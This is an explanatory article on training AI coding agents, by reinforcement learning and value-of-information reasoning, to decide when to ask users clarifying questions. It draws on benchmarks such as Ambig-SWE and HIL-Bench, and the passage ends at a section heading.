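# Training tool-using AI agents to ask the user: reinforcement learning with an explicit ask action

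## What the ask action is and how agents are trained to use tools

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as ones that read files, run code or search the web. It chooses each step based on what the previous one returned. Some agents also have a tool that sends the user a question mid-task, and a call to that tool is an ask action. Developers can train an agent to use this tool by reinforcement learning, and the hard part is teaching it when to ask. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

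Suppose the maintainers of a billing program tell a coding agent, in a one-line bug report, that the dates on exported invoices are wrong. The agent can read files, run tests, edit code or call ask_user(question). It reads the export code and finds that the program stamps each invoice with the server's local time. The two plausible fixes are to use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or each customer's own time zone, but the code and existing tests don't show which one the maintainers want. The agent can pick one or ask. Researchers call this an underspecified task, meaning that the instructions lack something the agent needs to do the task as the user intends.

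### The user's answer as an observation

One complete attempt at a task, with every action and every result, is a rollout. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, write it as a sequence:

τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T)

Each action a is a stretch of model output, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call. Each observation o is what the tool returns. In the invoice example, a₁ opens the export file and o₁ is its contents; a₂ runs the tests and o₂ is the list of passes and failures. If a₃ is the call ask_user("UTC or the customer's time zone?"), then o₃ is the reply, "the customer's." The agent then edits the code in a₄. Sun and colleagues define ask_user as one of the agent's tools, so the model produces a question the same way it produces a command to open a file, and the reply is added to the history on which the model bases its next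 action.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, gives a more general description. It treats the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the agent never sees the full state of the world and has to act on its history of observations. The maintainers' wish about time zones is part of that hidden state. The agent can uncover it by asking, but not by reading more files, because no file contains it.

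A training run includes thousands of rollouts, too many for human volunteers to answer the agent's questions, so researchers use a simulated user. This is a language model or program that has the missing details and replies to the agent. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite precisely written tasks in vaguer form, then gave the agent the vague versions. Their simulated user, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-Nano, could look up the precise versions.

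### Learning from an outcome reward

The simplest score for a rollout is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent completed the task. For a coding agent, the reward is often 1 if a set of hidden tests passes and 0 otherwise. Developers also train agents to imitate rollouts from a stronger model, but this requires examples of good behavior, while an outcome reward requires only a way to check the result.

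A score of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. Training therefore compares each score with a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, Li and colleagues give the advantage of rollout i as

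Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. (In practice a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Take eight rollouts of the invoice task, of which four pass the hidden tests. The mean is 4/8 = 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each successful rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

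The advantages depend on the success rate. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

The training step then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one. Changing a token's probability beyond a set limit brings no further benefit in training, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. Sun and colleagues use a version of GRPO with groups of eight and apply this step only to tokens the model wrote. File contents, test results and the user's answers stay in the rollout as context, but the model does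 not learn to produce them.

Each rollout has one advantage, and every token the model wrote in it gets that value. In a successful rollout, a useful question, the correct edit and an aimless look at an unrelated file all get +1. If the agent asks a good question but then gets the code wrong and the rollout fails, the question gets −1. Working out which actions earned or lost the reward is the problem of credit assignment, and some methods try to solve it by scoring individual steps.

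### The lucky guess

Suppose the agent asked about the time zone in two of the eight invoice rollouts and guessed in the other six. Both rollouts in which it asked succeeded, and two of the six guesses were right.

| What the agent did | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, then used the customer's time zone | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Guessed the customer's time zone | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Guessed UTC | 4 | 0 | −1 |

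*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, tests whether agents know when to ask for help. The paper criticizes the usual benchmarks for coding agents because an agent that guesses a missing requirement and happens to be right scores the same as one that asked about it. When developers use such a score as a training reward, they reinforce guessing as well as asking.

The outcome reward carries some information about asking. In the table, the rollouts with a question have an average advantage of +1, and those with a guess average −1/3. In general, the gap between the two averages is the success rate after asking minus the success rate after guessing, all divided by σ. The training signal for asking is therefore strong when guesses usually fail, and it weakens as guesses succeed more often. If hints in the code let a guess succeed nine times in ten, then in about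 53% of groups like this one all six guesses would be right, all eight rollouts would pass, and the model would learn nothing about asking from them. Repeated training on the same task can also shrink the gap, because each update makes the correct guess more likely. For example, the model may learn that this billing program uses the customer's time zone.

On a fully specified task, the gap disappears. If the bug report had named the time zone, asking could at best have matched the result of the rollouts that went straight to work, while using up a step and part of the rollout's length limit. The familiar task collections are fully specified in this way. Elfeki and colleagues list SWE-Bench (repairs to real software projects), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and BIRD (database queries) among those that supply complete specifications. An agent trained only on such tasks never gets a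 better result by asking, and if it does ask, training may teach it to stop.

One remedy is to build tasks on which guessing almost never works. Elfeki and colleagues admitted a task to their benchmark only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions. Training on such tasks removes most lucky guesses. But if the model never asks and all eight rollouts fail, their advantages are all zero. GRPO can reinforce a useful question only after one appears in a rollout.

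Sun and colleagues found that an outcome reward, which is based only on task success, improved a model's accuracy on vague tasks but did not teach it to ask the user well. They gave an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters an ask tool and trained it to find the functions in a codebase that a bug fix would have to change. With the outcome reward, its accuracy on vague requests rose from 38.6 to 56.8 on a 100-point scale. Its score for considerate interaction, which is the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user, fell from 43.7 to 42.5. When the reward also took account of the user's effort and preferences, accuracy was nearly the same, at 56.3, and the interaction score rose to 75.6.

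### Ask tools in current products

By late 2026, most of the well-known coding agents had an ask tool. The one in Anthropic's Claude Code is called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call can contain one to four multiple-choice questions with two to four options each, and an application can add a free-text field. The run stops until the user answers, however long that takes. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a similar tool named ask_user. Google's *Ask User Tool* documents one to four questions per call, which can be multiple-choice, free-text or yes/no, and the agent also waits for the answer. GitHub (2026) introduced an ask_user tool in its Copilot CLI in January, as part of a planning mode in which the agent settles the scope and design with the user before it writes any code.

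Other products let the agent keep working while it waits for an answer. Cursor, an AI code editor, at first offered its question tool only in its planning and debugging modes, and later extended it to every conversation. According to the Cursor changelog page *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, the agent can keep reading files, making edits and running commands, and uses the answer as soon as it arrives. OpenAI's Codex has moved in the same direction with its request_user_input tool. Vaughan (2026), in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*, describes an alpha version from early September in which questions queue behind a small on-screen counter and the user can answer them at any time or skip them. The release notes for version 0.166.0 of 29 October, as reposted in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), include a change to how these asynchronous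 questions are displayed, so the feature appears to have left the alpha stage.

An agent that keeps working while it waits for a reply does not follow the simple sequence of action and observation given above. The reply to a₃ may arrive as part of o₉, or not at all. If it does arrive, the agent may already have taken several steps based on an assumption that the reply contradicts.

The tool is also missing from some sessions. Claude Code does not offer it to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job. Vaughan notes that automated Codex sessions, with no one at the screen, can run without it. In Cursor, its availability depends on the model. In a thread on the company's forum, *Grok 4.5 cannot use AskQuestion tool*, a user reported that planning with that model produced questions in plain text, and a reply called this a limitation of that one model. For training,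 a plain-text question still counts as an ask action if the user can answer it and the agent then continues.

### Asking too little and asking too much

Elfeki and colleagues observe that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a way to ask the user questions but rarely use it at the right time. In their benchmark, human annotators removed or obscured three to five details in each task, and a tool called ask_human returned a detail whenever the agent asked specifically about it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, solved 86.0% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the details from the start, and 17.3% when it had to ask for them.

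This was mostly because it asked too little. Its questions recovered only 22.7% of the missing details, and it filled in the rest with assumptions. On the same tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 59.2%, but only 35.6% of its questions were about missing details, which is closer to the opposite error of asking too much. A single needless question does little harm, but each one has an interruption cost: the time, effort and attention it takes from the user. Elfeki and colleagues note that using an agent that asks fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand.

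The number of questions doesn't distinguish the two errors. The ask rate, the share of rollouts with at least one question, does so only if one also knows which tasks needed a question. An agent that asks on every task seems attentive when requests are vague and tiresome when they are precise. The *Ask user* documentation for OpenClaw, another agent with an ask_user tool, reserves the tool for decisions that belong to the user and excludes anything the agent can work out from the request, the code or a sensible default. By that standard, the agent may ask about the time zone but should find for itself the name of the file that holds the export code.

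### Questions for information and for permission

The question about time zones is an information question, in which the agent asks for a fact or preference it lacks. An agent can also make a permission request, asking the user to approve an action it is already able to take. For example, after repairing the code, it might ask whether it may regenerate last year's invoices, which would overwrite the stored copies.

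Claude Code separates questions about the task from requests for permission. Anthropic's documentation gives choosing a database for a new project as an example of the first and deleting files as an example of the second. The model decides when to call AskUserQuestion. A permission prompt usually appears when the model tries to run a command and the surrounding software checks it against the user's rules and holds it until the user approves. A model can also use its question tool to request permission, and then only the content of the question distinguishes the two. For example, one of Google's examples for ask_user is a yes/no question about whether to deploy an application now.

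An outcome reward can encourage an agent to ask for information, but it doesn't encourage asking for permission. The answer about time zones can make a failing test pass. Approval to overwrite the old invoices leaves the agent no better able to do the task, and a refusal can make it lose the reward.

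## When a question is worth its cost

An ideal agent asks a question when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, an idea that dates from the 1960s. The gain depends on how unsure the agent is, how bad a mistake would be, whether the user knows the answer, and how much work the agent has already done.

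### The ask-or-act rule

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents. The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each thing θ that the user might mean. U(θ, a) is the utility of taking action a when the user means θ. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over the possible meanings. If the agent asks question q instead, it receives an answer y, updates its belief to b_y and picks the best action under the new belief. Averaged over the possible answers, this is worth

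V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y)

The value of information of a question q is VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b). The agent should ask q if VoI(q) is greater than the cost c of a question. If it has several candidate questions, it asks the one with the highest VoI(q) − c, and it acts once VoI(q) − c is not positive for any of them.

Leaving cost aside, a question can't have a negative value for an agent that updates its belief correctly, because the agent can always ignore the answer. The value is zero if the same action is best whatever the user replies.

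### A request with two readings

Suppose the agent from the invoice example has read the export code and thinks it 70% likely that the maintainers want the customer's time zone and 30% likely that they want UTC. A correct repair scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the agent acts now, it should choose the customer's time zone, for an expected score of 0.7. If it first asks a user who is certain to know, it will score 1. Asking raises the expected score by 0.3, so the agent should ask if the burden of the interruption on the user is less than 0.3 on the same scale.

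Now suppose the user knows the answer only half the time. If the user replies "I don't know", the agent's expected score stays at 0.7. The expected score after asking is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, a gain of 0.15 over not asking. If the penalty for asking is 0.2, the agent should no longer ask.

In the original example, no file recorded the maintainers' choice. Suppose one does, and searching for it lowers the score by 0.02. The agent can then search and score 0.98. If it asks first and searches only when the user doesn't know, it scores an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.99 before subtracting the cost of the question. The question is therefore worth only 0.01, because it has a half chance of avoiding the 0.02 loss. The agent is as unsure about the time zone as before, but the harm from almost any interruption would now outweigh the benefit of asking.

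Usually the agent can't be sure that a file contains the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this case. Let p be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. This falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, since each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. Suppose a search carries a penalty of 0.02, and asking a user who is certain to know carries a penalty of 0.1. A successful search avoids the 0.1 penalty, so searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 20%. The agent should therefore search twice and then ask.

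Wang and colleagues also penalize each period in which the task remains unfinished, and they apply separate penalties for notifying the user and for the time the user spends answering. When delay is penalized, an agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, because the user may reply while it works. The asynchronous question tools in Cursor and Codex make this possible. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question, and the user has lost only the time spent noticing it. In the model, searches and users never return a wrong answer, which makes both look better than they are.

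### Stakes, and answers that change nothing

The value of a question grows with the stakes. If an agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong repair, an answer that removes all doubt is worth 0.3 when a correct repair is worth 1, and 3 when it is worth 10. Dong and colleagues tested this by giving an agent two guessing tasks with the same cost per question. Correctly guessing an animal was worth 1, and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. On the diagnosis task, their agent kept asking questions for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

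Their method has a language model estimate the probabilities and simulate the answers. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best tuned alternative by 0.34 points when a question cost 0.01 and by 1.36 points when it cost 0.05, but lost by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than acting immediately, so unless the result was chance, the model overestimated the value of the answers. The calculation also assigns the same cost to the tenth question as to the first, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

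A fact can matter a great deal to the user and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a person or simulated user holds facts missing from the agent's records. A solver calculates how much each fact matters to the choice of plan. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it has value.

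The benchmark pairs facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't. In one task, an early return time for one vehicle changes the best routes, while an early return time for another makes no difference. The four frontier models tested uncovered only slightly more of the facts that mattered (39–52%) than of the lookalikes (32–41%). Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning.

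Training an agent with a reward that penalizes gathering information doesn't guarantee that it will learn to weigh that penalty. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied this in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, using an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that could check its environment but couldn't ask a user. In a simple game, one of three boxes held a prize, and each check reduced the prize by a known factor. The model followed the optimal strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it didn't.

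The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on a file-reading task, with a reward that shrank each time it ran a test or executed code. The trained model always tested before it executed anything, even when testing reduced the reward by a relatively large amount. When the prompt included estimated probabilities during training, the model adapted to the size of these reductions, although its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. Some training rewards include a penalty for each question, which could produce a similarly fixed habit if the agent poorly estimates how likely its guesses are to be right.

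### REVOIR and the user's corrections

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that needs no training and calculates whether to ask or act while the agent runs. In the paper's question-answering experiments, a language model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intentions, updates the probabilities of those intentions, drafts the answer it would give next and estimates how good that answer would be. It estimates the value of answering immediately in the same way. REVOIR asks only if the best question has a higher estimated value than answering immediately, after subtracting costs.

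REVOIR also accounts for corrections, which the basic rule leaves out. Suppose the agent repairs the invoices using the customer's time zone. There is a 30% chance that the user has to correct it, at a cost d, and the agent then gets the repair right. Acting first is worth 0.7 + 0.3(1 − d) = 1 − 0.3d, and asking first is worth 1 − c. Asking is better only if c is less than 0.3d, which means a correction has to cost the user more than about 3.3 times as much as a question. If the two cost the same, the agent should act first, because the user will have to correct it only 30% of the time.

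This reasoning depends on the user noticing the mistake and the agent being able to undo it. If the program has already sent wrong invoices to customers, d is large and the agent should have asked.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences that the meal satisfies. They compared it with ReAct, which prompts a model to reason in writing between actions, and Reflection-DPO, which fine-tunes a model to ask questions by comparing its behavior with that of a teacher model that knows the preferences. All the methods used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

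| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (prompting) | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuning) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |

In the last row, REVOIR's prompt included the preferences of familiar users as examples. Even without these examples, REVOIR nearly matched an agent that asked eleven times as many questions. The ask-or-act rule accounts for only part of this result, which also depended on how REVOIR represented what the user might want. These versions kept a separate probability for each preference. Versions that instead weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% without examples, about the same as ReAct.

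The researchers also compared REVOIR with expected information gain, a common method that picks the question likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. This method can favor useless questions. If the agent thinks it equally likely that a customer or a tester found the invoice bug, asking which it was would resolve one bit of uncertainty. Asking about the time zone, at 70% to 30%, would resolve only 0.88 bits. The method would therefore pick the question about who found the bug, even though the answer wouldn't change the code.

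This comparison used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the user had no chance to correct the answer. REVOIR's best score was 0.553 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The version that maximized information gain reached 0.540 with 5.3 questions, and ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8. Answering without asking scored 0.495. These differences in quality are small, and the best score, 0.564, came from a method that sampled 20 ReAct responses at each step and used more than three times as much text.

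The benefit of REVOIR is clearer when users can correct the answer. At the highest setting for users' willingness to read and write, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and users made 1.3 corrections. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions and needed 1.7 corrections, for nearly the same score. It kept asking because its objective counts any drop in uncertainty as a gain, even one that doesn't improve the answer.

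All these users were simulated. In a small check, people agreed with the simulated user's verdict on 72 of 89 final answers, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated ones did.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, but some facts matter only in combination. In one Ask2Decide task, a 25-minute limit on ride length makes no difference to an agent that knows only the original records. Once the agent knows the other missing facts, even its safest plan can be 14% worse than the best one if it doesn't know about the limit. An agent that values one question at a time could therefore never ask about the limit.

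### When in the run to ask

In a long task, the agent doesn't make a single choice between asking and acting. It builds on its assumptions a little more with each step. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose that the value of an answer at time t has an upper bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0)(1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the work so far that rests on an assumption about the missing fact. In the invoice example, a perfect answer is worth 0.3 at the start. When half the work rests on a guess about the time zone, the answer is worth at most 0.15. If the penalty for asking is 0.2, the question stops being worthwhile once C(t) passes one third.

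The bound assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. That is true of a sent email but often not of a code edit, so a late answer can be worth more than the formula allows. Waiting can also make a question unnecessary, since an agent that asks at its first step may ask about something it would have learned from the next file. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts the chance to observe more and step in later as part of the value of staying silent.

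Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing in more than 6,000 runs of 84 task variants from LHAW, a collection of long tasks with details removed. They turned off the ask tool and delivered the missing fact themselves, in a message beginning with words like "By the way". The message arrived at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the agent typically needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing fact.

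The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (short tasks with many tools), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair). A missing goal means the instructions leave the desired result unclear, and a missing input means they don't say which data to use. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing detail | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
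|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

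On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through the run nearly doubled their success rate, from 0.40 to 0.78. Most of that benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, and agents that didn't know this produced JSON, a data format for programs. By the midpoint, two of three models had built their work around JSON and had to start again. Learning a missing input still helped until about halfway, perhaps because agents could find some of the data by exploring. But the late benefit was slight, since the gap between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one case in 28.

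The pattern for goals did not hold on the other tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal 70% of the way through the task succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This fits the idea that code is easy to revise, but it contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. On TheAgentCompany, success was so rare even with full instructions that the results show little about goals.

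Many of these figures come from few cases, such as 18 for goals on MCP-Atlas and 21 on SWE-Bench Pro. They also exclude the burden of interrupting the user, because the agent received the fact without asking.

In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks, the agents could decide for themselves when to ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to use the ask tool, so they would probably ask less often without that prompt. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal had lost most of its value by that point.

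GPT-5.2's ask rate of 52% doesn't show that its questions were unnecessary, although Gulati and colleagues describe it as asking too much. Every task lacked something, though agents could complete some of them anyway. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, but these rates depend on both the quality of their questions and their skill at the work. All three models date from late 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the ask rates may not hold for current agents.

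## Coding tasks with withheld details and a simulated issue author

To learn when to ask, an agent needs some training tasks that lack a detail someone else can supply. Coding tasks work well for this because software projects keep both the original request and a way to check the result. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a user files an issue describing a bug or missing feature. A developer then submits a code change, usually with new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. A program can later run the same tests on an agent's attempt.

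### Rewriting an issue

The original issue has to contain everything a developer needs, since a simulated author can't supply a fact that nobody wrote down. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 Python projects, is a common choice because human annotators screened out vague issues and faulty tests. A language model can screen larger collections. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether the issue makes the correct solution clear and whether the tests check only that.

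A language model then rewrites the issue to remove details. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize each of the 500 issues, instructing it to convey the general problem but leave out whatever a coding agent would need to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the full issue and less than 9% of its named entities.

One of the issues concerns Header.fromstring, a method in the astronomy library Astropy:

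| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Full issue, which the simulated author has | Header.fromstring should accept a byte string containing a complete header, but it fails on one in Python 3 |
| Summary, which the agent sees | Some method can't handle bytes in Python 3, although a related method accepts both text and binary data |

On one Astropy issue, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 asked which class or method fails, and the author named Header.fromstring. This was a good question because the answer narrowed the search from a whole library to one method. On another Astropy issue, Meta's Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds. The author had no information about any, and a workaround wouldn't have shown the agent the correct behavior.

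Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that real vague issues contain more code fragments, error messages, links and unfinished sentences than these summaries. They couldn't use real ones because no complete version exists for the simulated author to answer from. An agent trained on the summaries might learn to ask whenever an issue is short and smoothly written, though these traits are weak evidence that a real issue lacks anything. *Asking What Matters* (2026) instead removes chosen categories of detail, and includes a manual check of whether 50 of its 1,500 rewrites still read like plausible GitHub issues.

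### The simulated author and the three settings

In *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o also played the issue author. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and the paths of the files that needed changing. Its prompt required it to stay in character as a GitHub user, keep its answers short and provide only information directly related to the question. If a question was unrelated or the author was unsure, it had to reply "I don't have that information." The agent could write to the author at most three times, but each message could contain several questions.

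The researchers ran six models in three settings:

- In the Full setting, the agent had the complete issue and the developers' discussion, and couldn't ask questions.
- In the Hidden setting, it had only the summary and couldn't ask questions.
- In the Interaction setting, it had the summary and could question the author.

In the Interaction setting, the prompt told the agent that the user had held back details and instructed it to ask for them. Without such an instruction, the models almost never asked. Even with it, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only ask questions. The Interaction results therefore show how much the answers help an agent that has to ask, not whether it would ask without being told to.

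| Model | Issues solved in Interaction | Questions per issue | Solved when the agent got file locations | Solved when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 62% | 4.0 | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | about 55% | 6.0 | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.6% | 3.8 | 59.5% | 37.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26.8% | 3.5 | 36.9% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | about 7% | 4.6 | 13.2% | 4.6% |
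| Llama 3.1 70B | about 5% | 2.6 | 6.3% | 4.3% |

The approximate rates are weighted averages of the last two columns. For Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, they conflict with a passage in the paper that gives 46% and 41.8%, so these two models' success rates are uncertain.

Asking questions recovered much of the performance lost with the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate in the Full setting, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%. DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. Every model did significantly better in Interaction than in Hidden, but significantly worse than in Full.

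The abstract of *Ambig-SWE* reports that interaction improved performance by "up to 74%" over the non-interactive settings. This is a relative increase over the success rate in the Hidden setting, for the model that gained the most:

(Interaction rate − Hidden rate) / Hidden rate = 0.74

With a 74% gain, an agent that solved 20 of 100 summarized issues without asking would solve about 35. The gain must be relative, not in percentage points, because no model solved as many as 74% of the summarized issues even with questions.

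Some of the gain may have come from the simulated author knowing which files to change, since agents in the Full setting didn't have those paths. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of issues when it obtained file locations and 37.9% when it didn't, though it obtained them on only 9% of issues, and those may have been easier. An agent can usually find the right file by searching the code, but if the simulated author gives out paths during training, an outcome reward can teach the agent to ask the user for them instead.

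Strong models can sometimes succeed without the missing details. In the Hidden setting, Qwen 3 Coder worked on an issue about interpreting two-digit years, recalled published standards and correctly assumed which rule the author wanted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that such successes may also come from data leakage, since the issues and their fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. When a model remembers the withheld detail, training gives it no reason to ask.

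### Detecting that something is missing

In a separate experiment, each agent received either the full issue or the summary and could ask questions or not. The researchers tried three prompts, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model asked under the neutral and strongest prompts. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model asked when given the summary or did not ask when given the full issue.

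| Model | Neutral: asked on summary | Neutral: asked on full issue | Accuracy | Strong: asked on summary | Strong: asked on full issue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 74% | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 60% | 90% | 36% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 54% | 34% | 6% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 69% | 6% | 4% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 48% | 94% | 93% | 52% |
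| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Under the strong prompt, Llama asked almost every time and Qwen never asked, yet their accuracy was nearly the same and close to chance. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged asking more strongly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the intermediate prompt, at 84% accuracy. Prompting can therefore change how often a model asks without teaching it to recognize when details are missing.

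The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that read the code for ten steps and then asked a precise question counted as not asking, so the results may underrate models that investigate before they ask.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later ones have similar problems. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) compares the number of questions a model asks with the number the benchmark's annotators judged necessary. Nearly all models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, asked too few. Letting a model reason for longer improved its code but didn't make it ask more questions. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports better results from detecting missing details separately from writing the code. On vague versions of SWE-Bench Verified issues, a system that did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

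### What made the questions good

Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured question quality in two ways. They converted the agent's information before and after the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and calculated the distance between them, where a larger distance indicates more new content. They also had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and new they were.

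Llama scored lowest on both measures, with a distance of 0.101 and a grade of 3.58, because it asked few questions and phrased them broadly. The other models had grades of around 4. Qwen 3 Coder had the largest distance, 0.179, but needed six questions per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.171 with four questions, which the researchers attribute to it exploring the code first and asking only for what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know.

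Neither measure shows whether the agent needed the information. A file path and a required behavior can both count as new content. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information by the distance measure (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8%.

### LHAW and the removal of single details

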